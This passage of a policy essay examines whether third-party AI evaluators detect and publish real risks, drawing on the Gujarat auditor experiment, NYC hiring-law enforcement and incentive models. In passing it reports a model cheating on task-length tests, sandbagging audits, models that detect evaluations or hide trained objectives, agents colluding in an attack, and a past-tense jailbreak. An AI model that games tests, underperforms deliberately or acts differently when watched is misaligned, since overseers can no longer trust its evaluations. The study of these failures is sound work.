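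OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz concedes that the agreements may well fulfil that pledge, and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

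The right to publish is still in dispute. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the new arrangements. Anthropic says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but this leaves open how much of the evidence will be published with them. If a developer can remove any non-public information, as OpenAI could in the summer, evaluators with the deepest access can lose the most to redaction, because almost everything an employee sees is non-public.

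Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. Developers would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether any redaction affected its conclusions. But they also mention exit clauses as one way to reassure nervous companies. These would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published, so it could read the results before deciding whether the public should have them. They recognise the difficulty behind this idea, which is that as long as assessments are voluntary, a company risks its reputation by letting evaluators in and risks nothing by keeping them out.

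Even a report with honest redactions requires trust, because an embedded evaluator often has to give a conclusion without the facts behind it. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. Suppose, as before, that 10% of models have a serious flaw. An outside evaluator detects 20% of these flaws and publishes everything it finds. An embedded evaluator detects 60% but can publish only half of its findings, so its public reports include 30% of the flaws. If the developer doesn't fix the unpublished ones, a model with a clean report from the embedded evaluator still has a 7.2% chance of a serious flaw, compared with 8.2% for the outside evaluator. A reader who knows about the 60% detection rate but not the unpublished findings will put the chance at 4.3%, and that extra confidence is symbolic assurance, even though the embedded evaluator did the better search.

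Developers often fix problems that evaluators report to them privately, and METR says Anthropic has patched some of the flaws Rein found. When they do, the public is safer than the reports can show.

Working closely with a developer therefore probably helps an evaluator detect more risks, but also makes it more dependent on that developer. An evaluator that tests a public model loses little if the developer stops cooperating, but one that works inside the company, knows its systems and has no other way to study them loses far more, so even a small risk of exclusion gives it a reason to soften a report. Apollo Research, which wants embedded evaluation to succeed, warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

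### The reward for alarming results

The pressures described so far mostly push private evaluators towards reassurance. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay written when OpenAI's o1 was recent, that the market instead rewards alarming findings. A frightening new ability gets attention from journalists and on social media, and it makes almost as good a headline if the model shows it in 1% of attempts as in 50%. Careful work on how often a model misbehaves gets much less attention, so evaluators are under pressure to look for frightening abilities and neglect their frequency.

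Leicht thinks developers benefit too, because a model that could help someone attack a power grid is obviously powerful. A developer can promote that impression by choosing which evaluators get access and which results go into its system card. He adds that many evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations. Alarming results help that campaign, and mandatory evaluations would create more work for evaluators.

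Funders may reinforce the effect. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists media sentiment and past incidents among the factors that guide their decisions, alongside benchmark scores and market adoption. It describes how the system works but does not measure what donors reward. METR's large fundraising round overlapped with a summer of alarming incidents, but METR had also just finished its four-company assessment, so the timing is weak evidence that the incidents drew the funding.

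The two biases should leave different marks on published work.

| | Bias towards reassurance | Bias towards drama |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Familiar tests that most models pass | Tests likely to produce a first or a record |
| Wording | "No evidence" of a problem, with little about how hard anyone looked | The model "can" do something, with little about how often or under what conditions |
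| Results that go unpublished | Those that would embarrass the developer | Those in which nothing much happened |
| Later retests | Find problems that the first test missed | Find a smaller effect, or none |

Evaluators have published some results that went against an incentive to attract headlines or please the developer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 at first appeared to manage tasks that take humans about 13 hours in METR's test of task length. METR's reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some tasks, and discounting those cases reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. An evaluator that wanted a headline would have had a good reason not to look so closely. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 did not deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. But Apollo also reported clear signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, which weakened a result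 that OpenAI could have advertised.

The audience also affects an evaluator's tone. In the formal report on the Hugging Face attack, Ajeya Cotra and her co-investigators spent several pages on the limits of their data. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" and a major warning shot that might be the last. She said these were her personal views, and a blog post needn't read like a formal report, but far more people will repeat her warning than the report's discussion of sampling error.

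Both biases can operate in the same report. A developer that welcomes alarm about its models' abilities still has reason to resent an account of its own weak controls. Evaluators who want both attention and repeat invitations would then be dramatic about the models but gentle about the companies. The Hugging Face report fits this pattern a little. It tells a vivid story of agents conspiring on a message board and does not discuss OpenAI's safeguards, though leaving them out was a condition of the work. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report and the two exercises on internal monitoring are evidence against the pattern, since all three found fault with the companies' practices. The pattern could also have arisen because, until 2026, outsiders could test a model far more easily than they could examine the company that made it.

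## Do AI evaluations find real risks, and does anyone act on them?

Evaluators have published many unwelcome results about leading AI models. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, released by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines what consequences such results had. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. From these they drew 1,120 separate findings about frontier models, which they sorted as follows.

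| Group | Findings | Rule for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | A distinct finding about a frontier model |
| Adverse findings | 211 | A test result about an identifiable model or developer that may point to a credible hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks |
| Significant risks | 179 | The finding meets criteria that the researchers set in advance |
| Significant risks without an adequate public response | 154 | The company has not publicly documented a specific, proportionate mitigation and credited the finding |

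Only 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings (14%) drew a response that met the researchers' demanding standard. The company must have taken a specific step in proportion to the risk, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and must have said publicly that it acted on the outside finding.

A developer that privately fixes a flaw therefore counts the same as one that ignores it. Private fixes may well be common, and even patches that an evaluator has publicly confirmed, as METR did for Anthropic, don't count unless the company reports them. If developers had privately fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57%. Casper and his co-authors conclude only that there is "limited public evidence" that developers respond consistently.

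The study also leaves out findings that evaluators gave to developers but never published, whether or not anyone fixed them. Developers had only about three months to respond to the latest reports before the study came out. Some findings have no obvious remedy. For example, a report may show that a model is very good at finding security holes, but the developer may be selling that ability and may consider its existing safeguards sufficient. Casper has also co-written proposals for evaluators to disclose more and get deeper access, so he isn't neutral about whether the present system works.

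Even if developers made most of the fixes in private, the lack of a public record is a problem because readers can't tell whether a reported flaw is still there, and other developers can't copy the fix.

The researchers documented governments using 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) in policy, but only one case involved binding action.

### How could anyone measure detection?

The Belfer Center study starts from what evaluators found and published, so it can't count what they missed. The response rate could be high even if evaluators miss many flaws. Suppose again that 10 out of 100 models have a serious flaw, and that Evaluator A finds 2 of the 10 while Evaluator B finds 6. If developers fix both of the models A found, the response rate is 100% and 8 flawed models remain. If they fix only 3 of the models B found, the response rate is 50%, but 7 flawed models remain.

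Measuring how many risks evaluators detect requires knowing what there was to find. Researchers can plant flaws and see whether evaluators notice them. A second team can repeat an evaluation, as in the inspection back-checks that economists have tested experimentally in other fields. Researchers can also compare evaluators' reports with what went wrong after a model's release. No AI institute or third-party evaluator appears to have a published detection rate from any of these methods.

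Liu and Yang (2026) give an example of a full measurement in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, although their auditor was an AI model rather than an evaluation body. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. One kind of flaw made the model underestimate the danger to a particular group of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It saw only the models' predictions and was not told that any flaws had been planted.

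It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%). It also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failures described real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model at all. A simple script, written by people who knew what kinds of flaw to look for, found all 24 planted flaws. Figures like these help a reader judge how far to trust a clean report or a warning.

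AISI organised the nearest equivalent for a real evaluation body, a contest between two small teams of researchers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five language models and secretly trained some of them to underperform on certain tests. The other team had 160 hours of working time to identify these models, and later another 80 hours with more powerful methods. It misjudged most of the models both times, and its mistakes included false alarms and a miss.

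Taylor and colleagues say that one team and so few models can't support an estimate of a detection rate. Also, people trying to defeat the testers created the flaws, and accidental flaws may be easier to find. Still, an evaluator that cared only about looking competent would have chosen to publish a much more flattering result.

The share of planted flaws an evaluator finds also depends on who planted them and how. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring one country. They used these models to compare auditing tools, not organisations, and success varied greatly with the training method used to instil the behaviour. An institute that found 80% of the flaws in one such set of models might do far worse with another.

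### Few evaluations get a second look

Repeating an evaluation avoids this problem because the second team looks for whatever flaws the model has. But evaluations are rarely repeated. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) compiles about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark (a standard test). For 98.2% of these combinations, only one party had reported a result, which leaves about 900 where results from different parties could be compared. Both the developer and an outsider had published a result for 180 combinations. The developers' entries included none of the basic details needed to reproduce the test, and the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

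An exercise in late 2024 suggests that such comparisons could reveal differences in how institutes run the same test. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the American score was 96.4%. When the teams compared their code, they found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and given it different amounts of room to reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

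On a reading test, the American team scored the model at 82.7% and the British team at 73.3%. The Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model and asked it to reason step by step. The institutes tested harmless skills, such as reading and school mathematics, only to compare methods. But in a test of a dangerous ability, the same kinds of error could make a model look weaker than it is.

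A later exercise, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission, tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that participants used AI models to judge whether the agents had behaved safely, then checked these verdicts against human ones. The two AI judges disagreed with the humans about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. In the cybersecurity tests, agents ran into software bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some of those failures may have had little to do with the agents' ability. A single team might have missed both problems.

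### Checking reports against later events

Comparing old evaluation reports with later incidents would catch flaws that every tester missed, though only those that someone has since noticed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) takes a step towards this by matching public accounts of AI agents' failures with the contents of one benchmark, so that evaluators can see which kinds of failure their tests leave out. It can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed, because public accounts rarely include the number of agents that ran without trouble.

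OpenAI has made the most direct comparison so far between predictions of a model's behaviour and its behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use.

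They also checked OpenAI's usual method, which tests models on prompts that have caused trouble before. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual method and 50% for random guessing. The old prompts were evidently a poor guide to how a model's everyday behaviour would change, though they are still useful for finding out how it handles difficult requests.

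The simulation made large mistakes too. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in one form of cheating in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Overall, its predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change. It also measures fairly common misbehaviour, so it is little help in predicting a disaster that might happen once.

Williams and colleagues found that predictions from public collections of chats were weaker but still informative, so outside evaluators could try the method. But they would need the developer's data on how people use the released model to check whether their predictions came true. This check matters because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, as O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*.

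### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Outsiders did repeat an agency's work in the case of a much simpler kind of AI audit. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job candidates, since July 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

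In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

Many of the others may not have broken the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, the most important factor, or a reason to override other conclusions. An employer can skip the audit by deciding that its managers' judgement matters more than the software's score, and a job candidate has no way to check. An employer that expects an embarrassing result has a reason to read the rule this way.

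Gerchick et al. (2025) studied 44 published audit reports, all they could find by November 2024. They note that even some auditors have argued that these audits aren't holistic evaluations of the tools.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT services company, DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17.

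If all 17 problems were real and included the one that DCWP had flagged, DCWP's detection rate was at most 6%. The auditors may have read the law more strictly than DCWP, just as federal bank examiners may have been too harsh, but only a very large difference in strictness could explain a gap of 17 to 1. The figure also covers only employers' compliance with the law, so it doesn't show how many biased tools the private audits missed.

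DCWP had a legal mandate, and much of the evidence was on employers' public websites, so a lack of power or access can't fully explain its poor result. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the comptroller found inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, few inspections on the agency's own initiative, and inadequate reviews of the bias audits. These failings look like neglect or inexperience, and none of them suggests that staff were protecting the agency's reputation. Still, an agency that receives few complaints has little reason to look for violations.

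DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement across the agency's work. The commissioner brought that approach from the Federal Trade Commission, so the comptroller may have had little influence on the change. The comptroller's auditors could check another 32 companies to find out whether DCWP has become better at detecting violations or only more active.

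### Does evaluation reassure people just by existing?

Some critics think that even good AI evaluations do harm, because they shift the burden of proof from developers to outsiders. Many AI experts believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, so the critics want a developer to have to prove that its next model is safe before building it. With evaluations, the developer can go ahead unless an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous, and the outsider has limited time and needs the developer's permission. The critics also argue that respected evaluators make this arrangement look responsible, and that people who might have campaigned for strict laws work on tests instead.

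This is Edelman's argument about utility commissions applied to AI, and parts of it fit the evidence. If only one of 211 adverse findings led to binding action, then showing that a model is dangerous seldom forces anyone to stop. Who bears the burden of proof also matters most when tests are weak. A clean report from Evaluator B leaves a 4.3% chance of a serious flaw. Under current practice the developer can still release the model, but the same report wouldn't be enough if the law required developers to show that the chance was below 1%.

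Evaluators can reply that they have never claimed to prove safety. AISI has said that its evaluations aren't comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to designate any system as safe, so a developer that presents an AISI test as a safety certificate is misusing it. If evaluators closed down, developers would release their models with less scrutiny rather than face a heavier burden of proof, and legislators would have less evidence that stricter laws were necessary.

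But the disclaimers don't rule out symbolic assurance, which depends on what readers come to believe. Evaluators and developers also promote testing as a source of reassurance. The AI Security Institute writes that independent evaluation "supports public confidence and safety", and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, writes that outside assessments can "build confidence in safety claims". A thorough search can justify confidence, but without a known detection rate, nobody can say how much confidence a clean result deserves.

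The critics are therefore most convincing on how the public and politicians use evaluations, and least convincing in claiming that evaluation itself prevents stricter laws. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* takes a middle position, warning that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### Is the problem motive, methods, access or power?

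Evaluators may miss risks, or see their findings ignored, for reasons unrelated to protecting themselves. The table shows what each explanation could account for.

| Explanation | Why evaluators might miss risks | Why findings might go unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Weak methods | The tests can't reveal the flaw | Developers can dismiss a doubtful result |
| Poor access | Evaluators never see the relevant system or data | Evaluators can't check whether a fix worked |
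| No power to compel | Developers can refuse access | Developers can ignore the finding |
| Self-protection | Evaluators choose tests that are easy to defend | Evaluators soften their wording or don't press for a fix |

There is strong evidence that evaluation methods are weak. In AISI's contest, the testers had a strong incentive to find the planted flaws and no developer to offend, but they still misjudged most of the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current methods do not reliably assess either the abilities or the behaviour of AI models. For example, researchers have got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

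Some tests have also become too easy. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reported that many frontier models scored so highly on routine cyber tests that companies and outside evaluators struggled to measure their abilities. Cisco had built its own test because it had no better way to measure its new security models, and a client had asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark. Blame avoidance is a poor explanation for this shortage of hard tests, because companies that want to know how good their own products are have no reason to prefer an uninformative test.

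Evaluators' access also affects whether they find flaws. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the model's training data, and the team without the data failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but it is consistent with METR's experience at Anthropic, where METR found a flaw that would have been very hard to spot from outside.

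Evaluators' lack of power explains why their findings go unanswered better than it explains why they miss risks. Most evaluators can't order a developer to fix anything, so we would expect a roughly similar low rate of public responses even if every evaluator were fearless. Power alone isn't enough, however. The Federal Reserve could have ordered Silicon Valley Bank to act on the findings that remained open, and DCWP had a law to enforce.

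Most of the evidence that evaluators protect themselves concerns what they write. METR's investigators admitted that their relationship with OpenAI affected some judgement calls in drafting their report on the Hugging Face attack. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) found a broader pattern in 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, scoring each from 0 to 2 for how fully it disclosed different kinds of information.

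| What the report disclosed | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How the developer or funder chose and paid them | 0.15 |

Reputation theory would predict something like this, since describing procedures makes an evaluator look competent, while describing its access and funding may make it look dependent. All seven reports by Apollo, METR and AISI scored zero on selection and payment. But developers wrote most of the 20 reports, and they left out the same things even though they didn't have to worry about losing access. Secrecy agreements could explain some omissions, as could the lack of an agreed format for these disclosures. The scores measure only disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean the evaluation was poor.

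The 211 adverse findings are evidence against the simplest version of the self-protection theory, in which evaluators avoid embarrassing developers. A subtler version is harder to rule out because evaluators partly choose their own methods and access. An evaluator afraid of losing a developer's cooperation might accept three days with a model when it could have pressed for ten. If it then missed a flaw, it could blame the short deadline, and readers would attribute the miss to poor access.

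## Which arrangements reward evaluators for finding real problems?

An evaluator may be protecting itself, using poor methods and working with poor access all at once, which makes it hard to tell how much self-protection matters. An experiment can help by changing the evaluator's incentives while keeping the people, equipment and task the same. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) came close to doing this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

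### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant three times, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler fumes, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The scheme had safeguards on paper. For example, an audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports.

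Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

The researchers and the regulator randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
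- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks usually took place within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

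The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of these plants without warning the auditors, which allowed a direct comparison. The last row of the table is calculated from the study's estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
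| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Violations auditors reported, as a share of those in the back-checks | 35% | 86% |

If every violation that the auditors reported was real, 35% and 86% were their detection rates. If some weren't, the true rates were lower.

Readings for airborne particles suggest that auditors under the old system invented some of their numbers. The auditors put 73% of plants just below the legal limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, while back-checks put only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. An auditor who invents a reading saves the cost of measuring, and has good reason to place it just below the limit, where it is unlikely to interest the regulator.

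Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked under the new system. A lack of skill can't explain that difference, but money might explain part of it, since the new fee covered the cost of measuring and the old one often didn't. Duflo and colleagues argue, however, that without back-checks auditors would have kept the extra money or passed it back to the plants.

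The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed, but two results offer hints. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors at plants under the old system also became more accurate after an unexpected back-check.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

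The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Better information apparently changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on it.

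About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the new system did not clearly change that share. Evaluators' incentives would likewise have no effect on an AI developer that refuses to let them in.

A more basic reason for caution in applying the result to AI is that much of what the reform reduced was fraud. The auditors knew what to measure and wrote down false numbers. An AI evaluator that runs an easy test and reports the result honestly is still giving symbolic assurance. A back-check that repeated the test would only confirm the result, so the second team would need to be free to try something harder.

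### More inspections

The same economists ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time on the regulator's own inspections, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

The regulator had been concentrating its inspections on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest. Those plants could get ten inspections a year, while half of the plants got less than one. Random inspections found fewer extreme violators than targeted ones. Duflo and colleagues used the data to model the regulator's choices, and estimated that its targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, so its targeting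 could have been better still.

Random selection therefore seems to work well for choosing inspectors but poorly for choosing what they inspect. If an AI institute doubled the number of models it put through a standard set of tests, it might find few additional flaws. It would probably find more by letting experienced staff spend that time on whatever looked suspicious. But the desire to avoid blame encourages officials to give up this kind of discretion.

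A few random inspections are still worth doing, because a regulator that visits only the plants it already suspects never learns how many violators it has overlooked.

### Food inspectors who checked each other

Auditors in Gujarat had money at stake, but a trial in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, improved inspections without bonuses or penalties. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) describes how the county randomly assigned half its food inspectors to a peer-review programme. Daniel Ho is the legal scholar who found that restaurant grades were a poor guide to cleanliness, and Becky Elias managed the county's food programme.

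For 16 weeks, each inspector in the programme spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, scored the restaurant separately and compared their scores. The two disagreed about major violations in 60% of inspections. In an earlier article about the trial, Ho mentions two inspectors who watched a restaurant make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and couldn't agree on whether to cite it.

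The county used these disagreements to write clearer standards and train the group. The programme led inspectors to detect 17 to 19% more violations, mainly because those who had been reluctant to write citations began to write more.

The trial had no equivalent of a pollution reading, so some of the increase could reflect inspectors becoming stricter rather than better at finding hazards. But inspectors also learned ways to find them. One inspector with 18 years' experience routinely asked deli managers to take apart their meat slicers. A year earlier, a slicer that looked spotless but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak. A colleague who adopted this practice would find hazards that strictness alone would not reveal.

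King County later made restaurants display a public rating, with less encouraging results. Inspectors began to cite fewer critical violations. But the county had also hired observers who recorded how restaurants handled food without reporting to the owners, and they found no appreciable improvement after 18 months. The inspectors had probably become more lenient once a citation could publicly embarrass the restaurant. These were early results, and Ho and Elias helped to run both projects, but the second finding was unwelcome to the politicians who supported the ratings.

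Peer review may not work as well in more technical fields. Ho and Ouellette (2020), in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, tested it at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners searched the scientific literature more and were less likely to grant a patent at the first attempt. But the effects were substantially weaker, and the costs substantially higher, than earlier research had suggested. An AI evaluation probably has more in common with a patent examination than with a restaurant inspection, since reviewers need specialised knowledge and a lot of time.

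Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, reviewed the evidence on how governments improve officials' decisions. The few rigorous studies they found suggest that ongoing methods, such as peer review, monitoring and performance pay, work better than audits and appeals after the event. But performance pay encourages officials to trade quality for quantity. Ho and Sherman suggest that it would be harder to game if it were based on a third party's repeat inspection, as it was in the Gujarat experiment.

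### Bounties and vigilant incentives

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to argue that paying AI evaluators for each problem they find can backfire.

In their model, the government requires AI companies to submit to private evaluators, who can slow down a company they catch behaving unsafely. Each evaluator chooses whether to be high-quality, by investing in good staff and tools, or low-quality. The companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. An unsafe company works faster and is more likely to beat its competitor, but it risks a disaster.

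The government can pay evaluators in one of two ways. A bounty pays an evaluator only if it catches an unsafe company. A vigilant incentive always pays the evaluator, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that the evaluator missed an unsafe company.

Suppose a low-quality evaluator makes a profit of 0 and a high-quality one makes −1 before any government payment, because good staff are expensive. The payment is 1.2. The low-quality evaluator never catches an unsafe company, while the high-quality one catches 60% of them. The evaluator's final profit depends on how the companies behave.

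| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality evaluator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because there the evaluator's quality determines whether companies are safe. With a bounty, a high-quality evaluator deters companies from being unsafe, so it catches nobody and loses 1. A low-quality evaluator also earns no bounty but has no extra costs, so it gets a higher payoff. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the high-quality evaluator still has nobody to catch.

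With a vigilant incentive, the high-quality evaluator keeps its 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2. The low-quality evaluator fails to detect that its companies are unsafe, so it has to return the money and ends up with 0. Evaluators therefore do better by investing.

To find out how large the payment must be, let *g* be the payment, *r*<sub>h</sub> and *r*<sub>l</sub> the profits of high-quality and low-quality evaluators before payment, and *p* the low-quality evaluator's detection rate. The high-quality evaluator ends up with *r*<sub>h</sub> + *g*. The low-quality one keeps its payment with probability *p*², presumably because the model has two companies competing and the evaluator must catch both. It ends up with *r*<sub>l</sub> + *gp*². High quality pays better when

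*r*<sub>h</sub> + *g* > *r*<sub>l</sub> + *gp*².

Moving the terms with *g* to one side gives *g*(1 − *p*²) > *r*<sub>l</sub> − *r*<sub>h</sub>, and therefore

*g* > (*r*<sub>l</sub> − *r*<sub>h</sub>) / (1 − *p*²).

The payment must exceed the profit gap divided by one minus the square of the low-quality evaluator's detection rate. With a profit gap of 1, the payment must exceed 1 if that evaluator catches no unsafe companies, 1.04 if it catches 20% of them, and 1.33 if it catches half. A payment of 1.2 is too small in the last case, because low-quality evaluators too often face no consequences for poor work.

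The vigilant incentive has a weakness when companies are always safe. A low-quality evaluator then earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2 (top row of the table), so evaluators can become complacent, and companies may start taking risks again. In Bova and colleagues' simulations, where evaluators and companies copied whoever was doing best, many but not all evaluators invested in quality under the vigilant incentive.

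Bounties look better if evaluators can't change how companies behave. When companies are always unsafe, a high-quality evaluator catches 60% of them, so any bounty above about 1.67 makes the investment worthwhile. This assumption may be more realistic for accidental flaws. A developer can't choose to fix a flaw it doesn't know about, such as safeguards that fail when someone phrases a request in the past tense, although the prospect of a tough evaluator might make it search harder beforehand.

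The paper also warns that a reputation can act as a bounty. If evaluators win future work by becoming known for catching problems at companies, they have a reason to exaggerate what they find. Leicht described a similar incentive, in which journalists and donors reward alarming results.

### What the model assumes

The vigilant incentive depends on someone discovering the misses. In the model, the government always does. Suppose instead that it discovers only a share *v* of them. The threshold for the payment is then divided by *v* as well:

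*g* > (*r*<sub>l</sub> − *r*<sub>h</sub>) / (*v*(1 − *p*²)).

If the profit gap is 1 and the low-quality evaluator catches nobody, the payment must exceed 2 when the government discovers half of all misses, and 10 when it discovers a tenth. A payment of 1.2 works only if the government discovers more than 83% of misses. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently, but a government that could find nearly every miss would have less need for private evaluators.

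Checking a sample costs much less. If the government retests 20% of models and its own team finds 60% of serious flaws, it discovers about 12% of misses, so the payment has to be more than eight times the profit gap. Few governments would agree to that. They could instead threaten to take away an evaluator's licence, which puts all its future income at risk rather than one fee. Auditors in Gujarat faced this possibility too.

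Companies must also be able to tell a good evaluator from a bad one, or better evaluation won't deter them. This is fairly realistic for AI, because developers work closely with evaluators and see how thorough they are. But a developer with a choice may use this knowledge to pick the least thorough one. The model matches companies with evaluators, so they can't shop around as the plants in Gujarat did. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that companies would probably pay more for an evaluator they expected to be favourable.

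They also leave out collusion, though they admit that being first to market could be so valuable that a company would outbid any incentive the government offered. Random assignment makes such deals harder, but it works best with many evaluators. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, whereas only a few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, and a developer will soon know all of them. The back-checkers could also collude, and Duflo and colleagues mention this as a reason the gains in Gujarat might fade after two years.

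Finally, the evaluators in the model never accuse a safe company. If they could, an evaluator could always keep its payment by warning about every AI model, so a real version of the scheme would also need to penalise false alarms. The Gujarat bonus handled this better, because it rewarded auditors for matching the second reading and gave them no reason to invent violations.

### What could replace pollution readings?

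Two teams that measure the smoke from the same boiler with the same equipment can expect similar results. In AI evaluation, retesting a stored version of a model comes close to this, though there is no single equivalent.

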